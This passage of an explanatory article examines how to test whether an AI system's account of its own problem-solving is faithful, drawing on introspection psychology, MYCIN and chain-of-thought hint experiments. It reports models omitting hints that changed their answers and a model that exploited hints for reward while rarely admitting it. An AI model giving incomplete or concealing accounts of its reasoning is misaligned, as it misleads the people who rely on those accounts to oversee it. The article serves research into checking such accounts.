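# Can an AI system explain how it solved a problem, and how can its account be checked?

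## What an account of problem-solving claims, and what would make it true

An AI system's account of how it solved a problem is a kind of self-report, which is anything the system outputs about its own states or processes. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce such accounts on request. The accounts are usually fluent, but they may not be true. Their accuracy matters because people would like to use them to find the weak point in a design or to see what a diagnosis is based on.

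Suppose an engineer asks a model to design a lightweight bracket that holds a camera under a drone. The model returns a drawing with two hollow arms and a lattice inside them. The engineer asks how it arrived at the design. According to its reply, the model chose the overall shape first, because the camera's weight has to pass through the arms into the frame, then chose the size of the arms, and based the lattice on the structure of bird bones.

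That reply makes three claims about how the model designed the bracket: the order of its steps, a cause and an origin. All three could be false even if the bracket is excellent. An engineer who loads the bracket on a test bench until it breaks will learn a good deal about its arms, but not whether bird bones influenced the design. To check the reply, she needs some idea of what processes in a language model could make it true.

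### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the lists and adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the arithmetic for a standard layer, which in words (and leaving out some rescaling) is:

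output = input + attention(input) + MLP(input + attention(input))

The attention term moves information between token positions, so the numbers for "arm" can include information from "camera" twenty words earlier. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms the numbers at each position separately and often retrieves stored facts. The numbers at each layer and position are called the model's activations. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token it could output next, and the software picks one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token.

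The software then appends that token to the text and runs the model again. A design a thousand tokens long takes a thousand forward passes. Nobody wrote out the steps the model carries out in each pass. As Barez and colleagues point out, developers specify how a model learns, but training determines what it learns. So the engineer can't find out where the lattice came from by reading the program's code.

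Each forward pass can do only a limited amount of work, which is why visible reasoning helps. Visible reasoning, also called chain of thought, is intermediate text that the model writes before its final answer, and it improves accuracy on hard problems. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the arrangement to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds she loses all memory of what she has done. In each interval she can read the board and add one word. She would write down intermediate results, perhaps in abbreviations that only she can read, and much of what she worked out in her head would never reach the board. The board is all that passes from one interval to the next. For a language model the text plays that part. (Models do store some activations between passes to save time, but the store holds nothing that they could not recompute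 from the text.)

On this view, the written steps serve to carry the work forward, which is different from explaining it to a reader. Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that runs 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number is a sum of products of the earlier ones. A program that appends each result to a list needs the 14 to compute the 42, but the list shows none of the multiplication or addition. Another program might compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second. A third might add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten whenever it reads one, so that the list runs 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The third program would still work, but anyone who took its list at face value would be wrong about what the numbers meant.

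This argument establishes that written steps need not match the computation, but not how often they do. Levy and colleagues state without qualification that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation. The experiments they cite support only the weaker claim that the text sometimes leaves out factors that affected the answer, and that models sometimes do not use details they have written. It takes a test to find out whether the reasoning behind a particular bracket is such a case.

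### Three things the engineer might take for an account

If the model wrote visible reasoning while it designed the bracket, that text is a self-report made during the work. It is also part of the work because later tokens depend on it, so deleting a line may change the bracket's design.

The reply to "how did you get there?" is an after-the-fact explanation. The model generates it in new forward passes over text that already contains the finished design, so the reply can't have influenced the design. It is less clear what the model can draw on when it replies. Its visible reasoning may still be in the text, and its attention layers can also reach activations at earlier positions, where traces of the original computation may remain. Or the reply may rest only on what any competent reader could infer from the design.

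A statement such as "I usually settle the overall shape first" or "I favour light designs" is different again, because it describes a pattern and can only be checked across many occasions. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tested statements like this. They trained models to choose on behalf of invented characters, for instance Gregor Samsa shopping for a washing machine, according to hidden weights on five attributes such as noise and price. The training examples showed only the choices, not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers then asked for the weights. One large model became good at choosing well before it could report its weights accurately. Early in training, the weights recovered from its choices correlated 0.82 with the hidden weights, but the weights it reported correlated only about 0.25 with those recovered from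 its choices. After further training on choices alone, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A design process is much more complex than five numerical weights, though, so the result is little evidence of how a model would do with the bracket.

### Faithful, plausible, grounded

An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, and faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) makes this distinction for language-processing programs and criticizes researchers for often conflating the two. One of its examples is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and is used to explain another component's decisions. Its explanations will tend to be convincing, but nothing in its training makes them match how the decisions were made. The paper also describes the risk that a judge will read a prediction that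 a defendant will reoffend and mistake the attached explanation for the program's reasoning.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that even a good argument for an answer is an unfaithful explanation if the model reached the answer another way. If the reply about the bracket makes a sound structural case for hollow arms, the engineer learns that hollow arms are a good idea, but she still doesn't know whether the model used that reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats the warning for current models and adds that researchers cannot observe a model's decision-making directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions.

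Grounding is a further requirement, which Atkinson and colleagues separate from accuracy. A report is grounded if the process it describes causes it, so that a different process would have led to a different report. An accurate report can be ungrounded. Suppose the model did settle the bracket's shape before its arms, and its reply gives that order, but only because its training text was full of engineering textbooks that describe design that way. The reply is then correct only by luck. To test for this, an experimenter would have to make the model work in the opposite order and ask again. The change must not be visible in the text, since the model might otherwise change its answer just by rereading; altering the model's activations is one option. If the reply still puts shape first, luck better explains why the earlier reply was accurate.

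Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) points out that training data includes many examples of people describing their own thinking, so a model can produce introspective-sounding text without consulting anything inside itself. This is a reason to expect guesses of this kind. They are usually called confabulations, which are sincere-sounding accounts made up without access to the real process.

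### One process, several true descriptions

"What really happened" has more than one answer, because a process can be described truthfully at several levels. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) presents the standard scheme, which comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level covers the system's goal, the algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures that serve the goal, and the implementation level covers how hardware or software carries them out. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates the last level with a sorting algorithm that could be run as Python code on a laptop or C++ on another machine, or carried out by a person sorting index cards by hand. A description of the algorithm would be true of all three but omit their differences. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) divides the algorithmic level into what a model's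 internal states represent and what the model does with them. An account of the bracket might therefore be right that the model represented bird bones but wrong about how it used them.

An account can be true at one level and false at another. If a model adds two numbers along parallel internal paths but says it carried the one, it has the task right and the algorithm wrong. The bracket reply might be true of the written steps, where the shape comes first, but false of the activations, if they already encoded a lattice before the model wrote about shape.

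The table sorts the kinds of claim that later sections test. Its top row is coarser than Marr's scheme, because a list of steps is already a rough algorithm, but most accounts people ask for belong in that row.

| Level | A claim about the bracket | What would make it true | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and steps | The overall shape came before the arms | Decisions about the arms depended on a shape already fixed | Working records; changes to the problem; tests for top-down and bottom-up work; tracing a design's origin |
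| Algorithm | The model compared lattices by weight and kept the lightest | A procedure that would have picked differently had the weights differed | Changes to the problem that separate rival procedures; internal analysis; models with a known procedure |
| Activations | A representation of bird bones was active when the lattice appeared | A pattern with that content at that layer and position, with an effect on the output | Reading and altering activations; planting a state and asking about it |

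The rows overlap somewhat. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and an explanation of one may have to include the other. The evidence is also uneven. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for tracing a model's internal circuits explain how it came to output one particular token. A design that took a thousand forward passes is much harder to explain this way, so claims about the goals and steps behind it will rely more on behaviour and records. Tests of confidence don't fit neatly into any of the three rows. They compare a system's estimate of how likely it is to be right with how often it is right, and a system could do well on them without giving any account of its method.

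### The same question about people

Psychologists encountered this problem long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, choices and solutions. When asked why, they argued, people base their answers on general theories about what usually causes what.

In an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931, people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord moving. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. When asked where the idea came from, they gave answers like "It just dawned on me." Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the hint. Maier had shown some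 of them a decoy beforehand, a weight twirled on a cord, which he knew to be no help. Everyone who had seen the decoy credited it and denied that the real hint had played any part.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the experiment that matters most for checking accounts. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five things between readers: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, then reported how each factor had influenced each rating. Because the experimenters had varied the factors, they could compare reported influence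 with actual influence. They also asked a second group, who had seen no file, how the factors would influence such ratings, giving them only one-line descriptions ("Suppose you knew that someone was quite physically attractive...").

For the intelligence rating, the readers' reports were very accurate, correlating 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' answers correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports were inaccurate, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about equally badly. The two groups agreed closely with each other on all four ratings, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99.

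Given the 0.98, the 0.94 looks like the result of common knowledge about what makes people seem intelligent, which happens to be right in this case. On its own, the 0.94 would look like good evidence of self-knowledge. But if the readers had real access to the intelligence judgment and merely agreed with the outsiders, it is hard to see why that access failed on the other three judgments. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess from a general description.

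The main reply is that people report the contents of their thought much better than its causes. Nisbett and Wilson accept much of this, including that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and plan, and often what intermediate results they reached. One of Maier's subjects, a psychology professor, described imagery of monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he had the imagery and that it may even have helped, but deny that it was the process by which he solved the problem. In another of the 1977 studies, passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, yet nobody spontaneously mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that critics of introspection have misread this case because they expect people to introspect the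 psychological causes of a decision, when the proper target is the decision process itself. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, whom *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* places at the opposite pole of the debate from Nisbett and Wilson, defended verbal reports as a rich source of data when combined with other data.

The reply seems right, but it helps only with the engineer's questions about content, such as "Did bird bones come up?" The 1977 evidence still casts doubt on answers to questions about causes, such as "Is that where the lattice came from?" Nisbett and Wilson admit that this evidence has limits. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, some passers-by may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly, and the studies cannot show that accurate reports are impossible. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson,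 Hall and colleagues (2006) remarked that the 1977 paper was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but that no experimental programme was continuing its work.

None of this is evidence about language models, but the same comparison with an outsider can be applied to them. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li (2024) proposes nearly the same control: a model has privileged access to itself only if it explains itself better than a second model that has equal resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

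The engineer, then, needs to know whether an account of how the bracket came about is correct at the level of its claim, and whether the system has any way of knowing that it is. The engineer can answer the first question using records, behaviour and activations. Answering the second requires changing the process to see whether the account changes with it, and comparing the account with an outsider's guess.

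## Asking for the account and turning it into testable claims

When the engineer asks how the model designed the bracket, the model can draw on three sources: a stored record of the work (visible reasoning, earlier drafts, or logs of the software tools it used), activations that its attention layers can still access, and general knowledge of how people usually design brackets. The reply doesn't show which source each sentence came from, and "I settled the overall shape first" could come from any of them.

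### Reading back a record

Some older programs explained themselves from a record of what they had done. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections by applying if-then rules taken from medical experts. Whenever it asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to ask for the reason, and then HOW to see where a fact had come from. MYCIN found the answers in a "history tree" that it built as it worked, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node held a goal, such as identifying the organism, along with the rules MYCIN had tried and whether each had succeeded or why it had failed.

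In a sample session, MYCIN displays a question about whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category, then lists three facts already established and the rule it is trying to apply. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) for one family of bacteria. A second WHY moves up the tree to show that the category is needed to identify the organism. HOW moves down the tree, and when the doctor uses it to ask where the result of a staining test came from, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

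Because the tree included failures, MYCIN could also explain why it had ruled out streptococcus. It looked up the rules for identifying streptococcus and reported why they had failed.

These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, since MYCIN printed the same rule it had run. But they left out a lot, as Clancey found when he tried to teach medical students with them (*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*). MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight, but no record of the reason, which is that the drug builds up in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. It also couldn't explain why it looked into meningitis before asking whether the infection was bacterial, because the rule's author had put the conditions in that order without recording why. When several rules served the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, so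 the answer to "Why did you consider this first?" was often that the rule had a lower number.

A language model has roughly the opposite strengths. It can readily explain why tetracycline harms young children, or why it makes sense to settle a bracket's shape before its arms, but it keeps no list of the steps its forward passes carried out. Its visible reasoning can leave out much of the computation, even though it may look like a history tree. Tool logs are closer to MYCIN's record. If the model ran a stress calculation, the log can show when the calculation ran and what it returned, but not why the model ran it.

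### What a later token can reach

Suppose the model has 60 layers, and the word "lattice" is at position 400 in the conversation. The engineer's question ends at position 1,030, where the model begins its reply. What can the forward pass at position 1,030 recover from position 400?

At each layer, attention can read from the current position and all earlier ones. In the equations that Barez and colleagues give, it reads the numbers that the layer below produced at those positions. If layer 19 produced a representation of bird bones at position 400, layer 20 can read it directly when the model replies, but the first 19 layers can't. If the representation appeared only at layer 58, just the last two layers can read it, which leaves little computation to turn it into words. Information moves forward through the text and up through the layers, and it can return to the first layer only as a token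 the model has written.

Later passes cannot read the last layer's output, because no higher layer exists to read it. That output only sets the probabilities for the next token. If the model gives "lattice" 55% and "foam" 40%, and the software picks "lattice", later passes receive the word "lattice" but neither percentage, though lower layers may still hold some trace of "foam".

Attention also reads selectively. Each attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within a layer) turns the activations at every position into two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. The current position produces a third list, called a query. The head compares the query with the keys to set a weight for each position, then adds up the values using those weights. The head can't use any information that the keys and values leave out. It also can't access the weights from earlier passes, which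 would show what the model was attending to when it wrote "lattice".

The engineer's question cannot change the activations at position 400, because no position reads from later ones. But if the software deletes the visible reasoning before passing her question to the model, the activations at those positions are lost too, and the model processes the finished design as if it had written the design without any reasoning.

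There is evidence that some reachable states affect the reply, though others may not. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues added a representation of a concept, such as cats, to the activations of a 32-billion-parameter model called Qwen2.5-Coder while it processed a first exchange. They kept the text of the exchange fixed and removed the addition before asking whether the model detected an injected thought. With a prompt that explained how such information could reach a later answer, the addition raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. So an earlier state can affect a later answer without appearing in the text. Reporting why it chose a lattice would require much more of a model, and tests of access to internal states have to check for that ability.

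### A convincing story without access

A model can use general knowledge to infer a likely route from the problem to the finished drawing, as any engineer could. Its account will fit the drawing because it started from the drawing, and it will sound like good practice because the model learned from good practice. Readers judge the account by these same two qualities, so it would be just as convincing if the model had no access to its own design process. Similarly, in Nisbett and Wilson's study, outsiders who hadn't seen the file could match the reports of people who had read it.

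A single reply can mix the sources. The model might take the order of its steps from its visible reasoning and add a reason it has only just inferred. If the engineer then confirmed the order, that would not be grounds for trusting the reason.

### When to ask

Psychologists have faced similar choices about when to question people. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed that people who think aloud report what they are attending to at that moment, which is held in short-term memory, and that this barely disturbs their work. Problems arise when the experimenter asks for something the person would not otherwise attend to, such as a motive for each move. Asking during the task changes what the person does, and asking afterwards makes them infer an answer instead of remembering it. Ericsson and Simon used this to explain the inaccurate reports Nisbett and Wilson had collected.

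They also distinguished questions about one occasion from general questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" A person who has solved fifty puzzles may piece together an answer to the general question from the few that come to mind.

Later experiments support part of the theory. In *The validity of verbal protocols* (1989), Russo, Johnson and Stephens had 24 students work on four kinds of problem, either silently, thinking aloud, or reporting their thoughts immediately afterwards. The reports given afterwards showed substantial forgetting or fabrication on all four, judged against what people said while thinking aloud. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) also found that reports given during a decision revealed more about its steps than reports given afterwards.

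But thinking aloud also changed how accurately students performed some tasks. In the 1989 experiment, it lowered their accuracy by 14 percentage points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. The theory allowed for this, since that task already strains short-term memory. But thinking aloud also raised accuracy by 20 points when students chose between gambles, though that task met Ericsson and Simon's conditions for leaving performance unchanged. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should check the effect of verbal reports in each case instead of relying on theory.

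The same check makes sense for a language model, where the risk may be greater. If the engineer asks for a running commentary, it becomes part of the text the model continues from, so a model told to announce its overall plan may make one it wouldn't otherwise have made. She can have the model design the bracket many times with and without the commentary and compare the results. If the two sets of brackets differ, the commentary may accurately describe how the model works when it comments, but it is a poor guide to how the model works when it doesn't.

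Asking straight after the design avoids this, because the reply comes too late to change the bracket. All three sources may still be available then. In a fresh conversation, the available sources depend on what she pastes in. If she pastes in only the problem and the final drawing, the model has general knowledge and what it can infer from them. If she pastes in an exact copy of the whole conversation, it can recompute the original activations, provided nobody altered them along the way. The first kind of fresh conversation is useful as a control. If the model gives the same account there, the fact that the original account matches the usual way of designing brackets isn't evidence that the model had access to anything more.

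### How the wording changes the answer

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether irrelevant wording changes what models report about themselves. He gave four models from late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) the impossible task of satisfying a data checker that rejected every submission and demanded something new each time. With every tool call, each model also had to describe its state in a few words and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

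In half the runs, the models could also call a tool described as one that "clears internal caches and resets the system to a neutral processing state". It did nothing except return a message that the reset was complete. In the other runs, the models instead had a tool that only returned a message that the system was operational. Each model did ten runs with each tool, for a total of 80 runs and about 4,000 tool calls.

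After a model used the "reset" tool, its next strain rating was on average 1.17 points lower. The drop ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already low, to 1.52 for Gemini. After the neutral tool, the drop ranged from zero for Claude to 0.57 for Grok. The neutral tool serves as a comparison because the models controlled when they called either tool. If they tended to call one when their ratings were at a peak, some drop would follow anyway. GPT-5.1 was the only model for which the difference between the tools was small enough to be chance.

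Szeider did another 120 runs to look for the cause. When he kept the soothing description but made the tool's response blander, ratings dropped by an average of 1.29 points, about as much as before. A neutral description with the original response had no effect on GPT-5.1 but still lowered the other three models' ratings. He then told the models to base their ratings only on task progress and to treat words like "strain" as cosmetic. Gemini and Grok still lowered their ratings after a "reset", Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to show whether the effect persisted. The abstract's claim that the instruction does not suppress the effect therefore rests on two of the four models.

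Szeider held the state of the task fixed, since no submission succeeded, but he could not hold the models' activations fixed. He compares the result to a placebo. A patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may really feel less pain. Likewise, the description may have changed something inside the model that the rating accurately reflected. Either way, the rating is a bad guide to how the task is going. The experiment also tested ratings of strain, not accounts of how a model solved a problem.

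The engineer can adapt the method to remove the placebo problem by adding a message only after the bracket is finished, when it can't change how the bracket was designed. She could copy the conversation, add "Layout stage complete" to one copy and "File saved" to the other, and then ask in both how the design was made. If replies in the first copy more often describe the overall shape as coming first, the message has changed the account without changing the process.

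Even a neutral question can be ambiguous. *Why a lattice?* can mean either what led the model to choose one or what makes it a good choice, and a model may be able to answer the second question even if it can't answer the first. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that simple questions put to MYCIN, an early system, could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before. MYCIN restated its interpretation of each WHY before answering. The engineer can avoid some of the confusion by asking what the model decided first, or what it changed after its first draft.

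An open question gives fewer hints than a list of options, but it may miss information that a list would bring out. The model that vgel and colleagues studied could not name the injected concept when asked openly. When they gave it a list of nine concepts, its activations a few layers before the output favoured the right answer for some of them, such as "programming" with a probability of 0.92, but almost never for "cats" or "bread". But a list can also lead a model to pick an option when it has no information about the answer. It is best to ask the open question first and then, in a separate copy of the conversation, offer a list in shuffled order that includes "no fixed order" and an option the records rule out.

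One reply is also only one sample, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. The engineer can regenerate the reply twenty times from the same point in the conversation. If thirteen replies put the shape first and seven put the arms first, at least seven are wrong, since the bracket was designed only once. If all twenty agree, they may all be repeating a textbook explanation, so she also needs twenty replies from a fresh conversation for comparison.

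### Five sentences, eight claims

Suppose the engineer has asked straight afterwards, with an open question, and received this account:

"I settled the overall shape first, because the camera's weight has to pass through the arms into the frame. I then made the arms just thick enough for that load. I rejected solid arms because they were too heavy. I put a lattice inside the hollow arms to stop them from buckling. I based the lattice on bird bones."

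The first sentence alone contains three claims, each of which could be true or false independently. The table splits the account into claims and gives an observation that would refute each one.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model settled an overall shape | A step occurred | The drafts show separate parts, with no common outline until the model joins them at the end |
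| It did this before sizing the arms | One step came first | A draft fixes the arms' thickness while the outline is still changing, and the final drawing keeps that thickness |
| The path of the camera's weight determined the shape | A reason caused a choice | When the weight no longer passes through the arms, the model draws the same shape just as often |
| The load determined the arms' thickness | A reason caused a choice | The arms stay equally thick when the camera weighs three times as much |
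| The model considered solid arms | A step occurred | They appear nowhere in a complete record, and a method known to detect the idea in the activations finds no trace of it |
| It rejected them because of their weight | An alternative was rejected for a reason | Told that weight doesn't matter, the model avoids solid arms just as often |
| The risk of buckling led to the lattice | A reason caused a choice | The model adds a lattice just as often to arms too short and thick to buckle |
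| The lattice came from bird bones | A source caused a choice | Suppressing the representation of bird bones while the model designs leaves the lattice unchanged |

A single record can refute the claim about order. Refuting a claim about causes usually takes many runs, because the model may produce a different bracket each time even when the problem stays the same. The refutation is also less certain. If the shape stays the same after the load moves, the load may still have determined the original shape, and something else may have led to the same shape after the move.

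The claim about solid arms is the hardest to refute, because a model can consider something without writing it down. MYCIN's history tree included failed rules, so it would have shown whether the system had considered an idea. For the bracket, the idea's absence from the visible reasoning is weak evidence against the claim, so the table also includes a search of the activations, using a method already shown to find the idea when it is present.

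Some sentences contain no testable claim. If the model had written "I carefully balanced strength against weight", almost any bracket and any record would fit. Ericsson and Simon describe the same weakness in people's accounts. A person who is asked whether they used subgoals to solve a problem can easily say yes without consulting any memory of the work. If they at once describe a specific subgoal that is relevant to the problem and fits other evidence, it is harder to explain the answer without supposing that they remember it. So the engineer should ask which dimension the model changed to save weight, and what it was before. If the model answers that it cut the arms' walls from three millimetres to two, she can look for a draft with three-millimetre walls.

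## Testing the account by changing the problem

If the load determined the thickness of the bracket's arms, as the model's account has it, the arms should come out thicker when the engineer reruns the design with a camera three times as heavy. The engineer can also test details that are missing from the account. The client's name doesn't appear in it, so changing the name in the brief should make no difference beyond the usual variation between runs.

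Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. They illustrate incompleteness with a result from Matton and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a couple of good qualities, was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender.

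Matton and colleagues turn this test into a score. For each factor in a question, they measure how much a model's answers shift when the factor changes and how often the model credits that factor in its explanations, then correlate the two. Nisbett and Bellows did much the same with the readers of the job applicant's file. Luo and colleagues found correlations between 0.62 and 0.78 for three fairly small recent models on questions designed to bring out social stereotypes. On questions where a user's passing opinion had changed the answer, the correlations for the two models they tested were only 0.27 and 0.34.

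### Planting a hint

In most real problems, nobody knows in advance which factors matter, so researchers add one themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. These features shifted the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their visible reasoning.

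In the usual procedure, a researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question, records its answer, then asks again with a hint that points to a different option. If the answer switches to the hinted option, the researcher checks whether the hint appears in the visible reasoning as a reason for the answer. The researcher sets aside cases where the answer doesn't switch, since there is no influence to report.

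The best-known use of this test is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They tried six types of hint on two reasoning models, trained to write long visible reasoning before they answer. By Young's account, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly, and then the gains levelled off. A model that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

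These rates need a correction for chance, because a model sometimes changes its answer at random. Suppose a researcher asks 200 four-option questions with and without a hint. With the hint, 60 answers switch to the hinted option, and 20 switch to one of the other two options. The visible reasoning mentions the hint in 18 of the 60 cases, a raw rate of 30%.

The hint gave the model no reason to pick either of the other two options, so those 20 switches look like noise, at about 10 per option. If noise produces as many switches to the hinted option, it accounts for about 10 of the 60 switches, and the hint caused the other 50. The corrected rate is then 18 out of 50, or 36%.

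Chen and colleagues' score, as Luo and colleagues restate it, has the same form:

score = the smaller of (raw rate ÷ α) and 1

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that corrects for answers that switched by chance. In the example α is 50/60, so the corrected rate is 0.30 divided by 50/60, or 36%. The calculation assumes that the reasoning never mentions the hint when the answer switched by chance. If it mentioned the hint in two of those cases, the true rate would be 16 out of 50, or 32%.

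The correction matters more when the hints are weak. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that randomness and sensitivity to wording made models switch answers about 1% to 5% of the time, while hints made reasoning models switch about 10% to 30% of the time. With a weak hint and a noisy model, chance could explain up to half of the switches. In the invented example, though, sampling error is the bigger problem, because with only 60 cases the margin of error on the raw 30% is about 12 points either way, twice the size of the correction.

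### What newer models do

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published weights, using 498 questions and his own versions of the six hints. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, excluding those where the hint only reordered the options. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the visible reasoning had relied on the hint in 69.7% of cases. Young did not correct for chance. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

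The type of hint mattered a good deal.

| What the hint told the model | Cases where it changed the answer | Reasoning credited the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had picked this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% |
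| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Young observes that models were least open about social pressure and most open about breaking rules. This is somewhat reassuring for people who read visible reasoning to catch cheating, but it helps the engineer less, because the engineer's brief is more likely to contain a colleague's opinion than an illicitly obtained answer.

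DeepSeek-R1 credited the hint in 74.8% of cases, nearly double the 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. The last can make a large difference. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), he compared three ways of classifying the same data and got overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked first by one method and seventh by another.

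The professor hint shows how this can happen. One classifier first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and passed only unclear cases to a panel of models. It counted 97.3% of the reasoning texts as acknowledging the hint. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, counted 53.9%. A model can mention the professor and work through the problem without acknowledging that the professor's opinion determined its answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which applied the test to medical questions, treats its keyword counts as lower bounds because a search can miss subtle acknowledgements, but Young's figures show that such counts can also be far too high.

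The result also depends on which text the researcher reads. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found that the models mentioned the hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, which seems too strong because a final answer is usually short and leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. But an engineer who reads only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

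Some current models still acknowledge hints at low rates. Luo and colleagues used passing remarks by the user as hints, such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options", and found chance-corrected acknowledgment rates of 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B. Given these results and Young's, no single figure describes how often current models acknowledge a hint, because the rate depends on the model, the hint and the judge.

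The engineer can run a version of this test even though a bracket has no list of options. She could have the model design 50 brackets from her brief and another 50 from the same brief with one extra sentence: "My colleague is fond of lattices." Suppose 20 of the first set have lattices and 45 of the second. About 25 of those 45 must have a lattice because of the remark, though she can't tell which ones. If only 9 of the 45 accounts mention the colleague, at least 16 of those 25 designs have accounts that leave out a cause of the design.

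### Is an omission a falsehood?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers have read too much into these results. A model's computation is spread over many layers and positions, so any account in ordinary language has to compress it. Reasoning that omits a hint may therefore be incomplete but accurate in what it includes. They first reproduced the earlier findings on three small models, whose reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of cases. Then they looked for signs that the same reasoning still mattered.

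Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several responses would mention the hint. With the professor hint and 16 responses, that chance was close to 0.9 for one model, Gemma-3-4B, but below 0.5 for the other two. The researchers infer that Gemma-3-4B could report the hint but left it out of most accounts. However, a model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its responses would also have about a 0.9 chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. The engineer normally reads one account, so the 13% matters more to her. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions were random, the chance would have grown similarly with extra responses for every kind of hint. For the three small models, it hardly grew when the hint was in hidden tags or in a pattern of black squares. This suggests that models treat a professor's opinion as worth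 mentioning, but it doesn't explain why they usually leave it out.

Their other main argument separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. It can act on the answer directly, or it can change the written reasoning, which then changes the answer. They measure both by mixing questions and reasoning from different runs:

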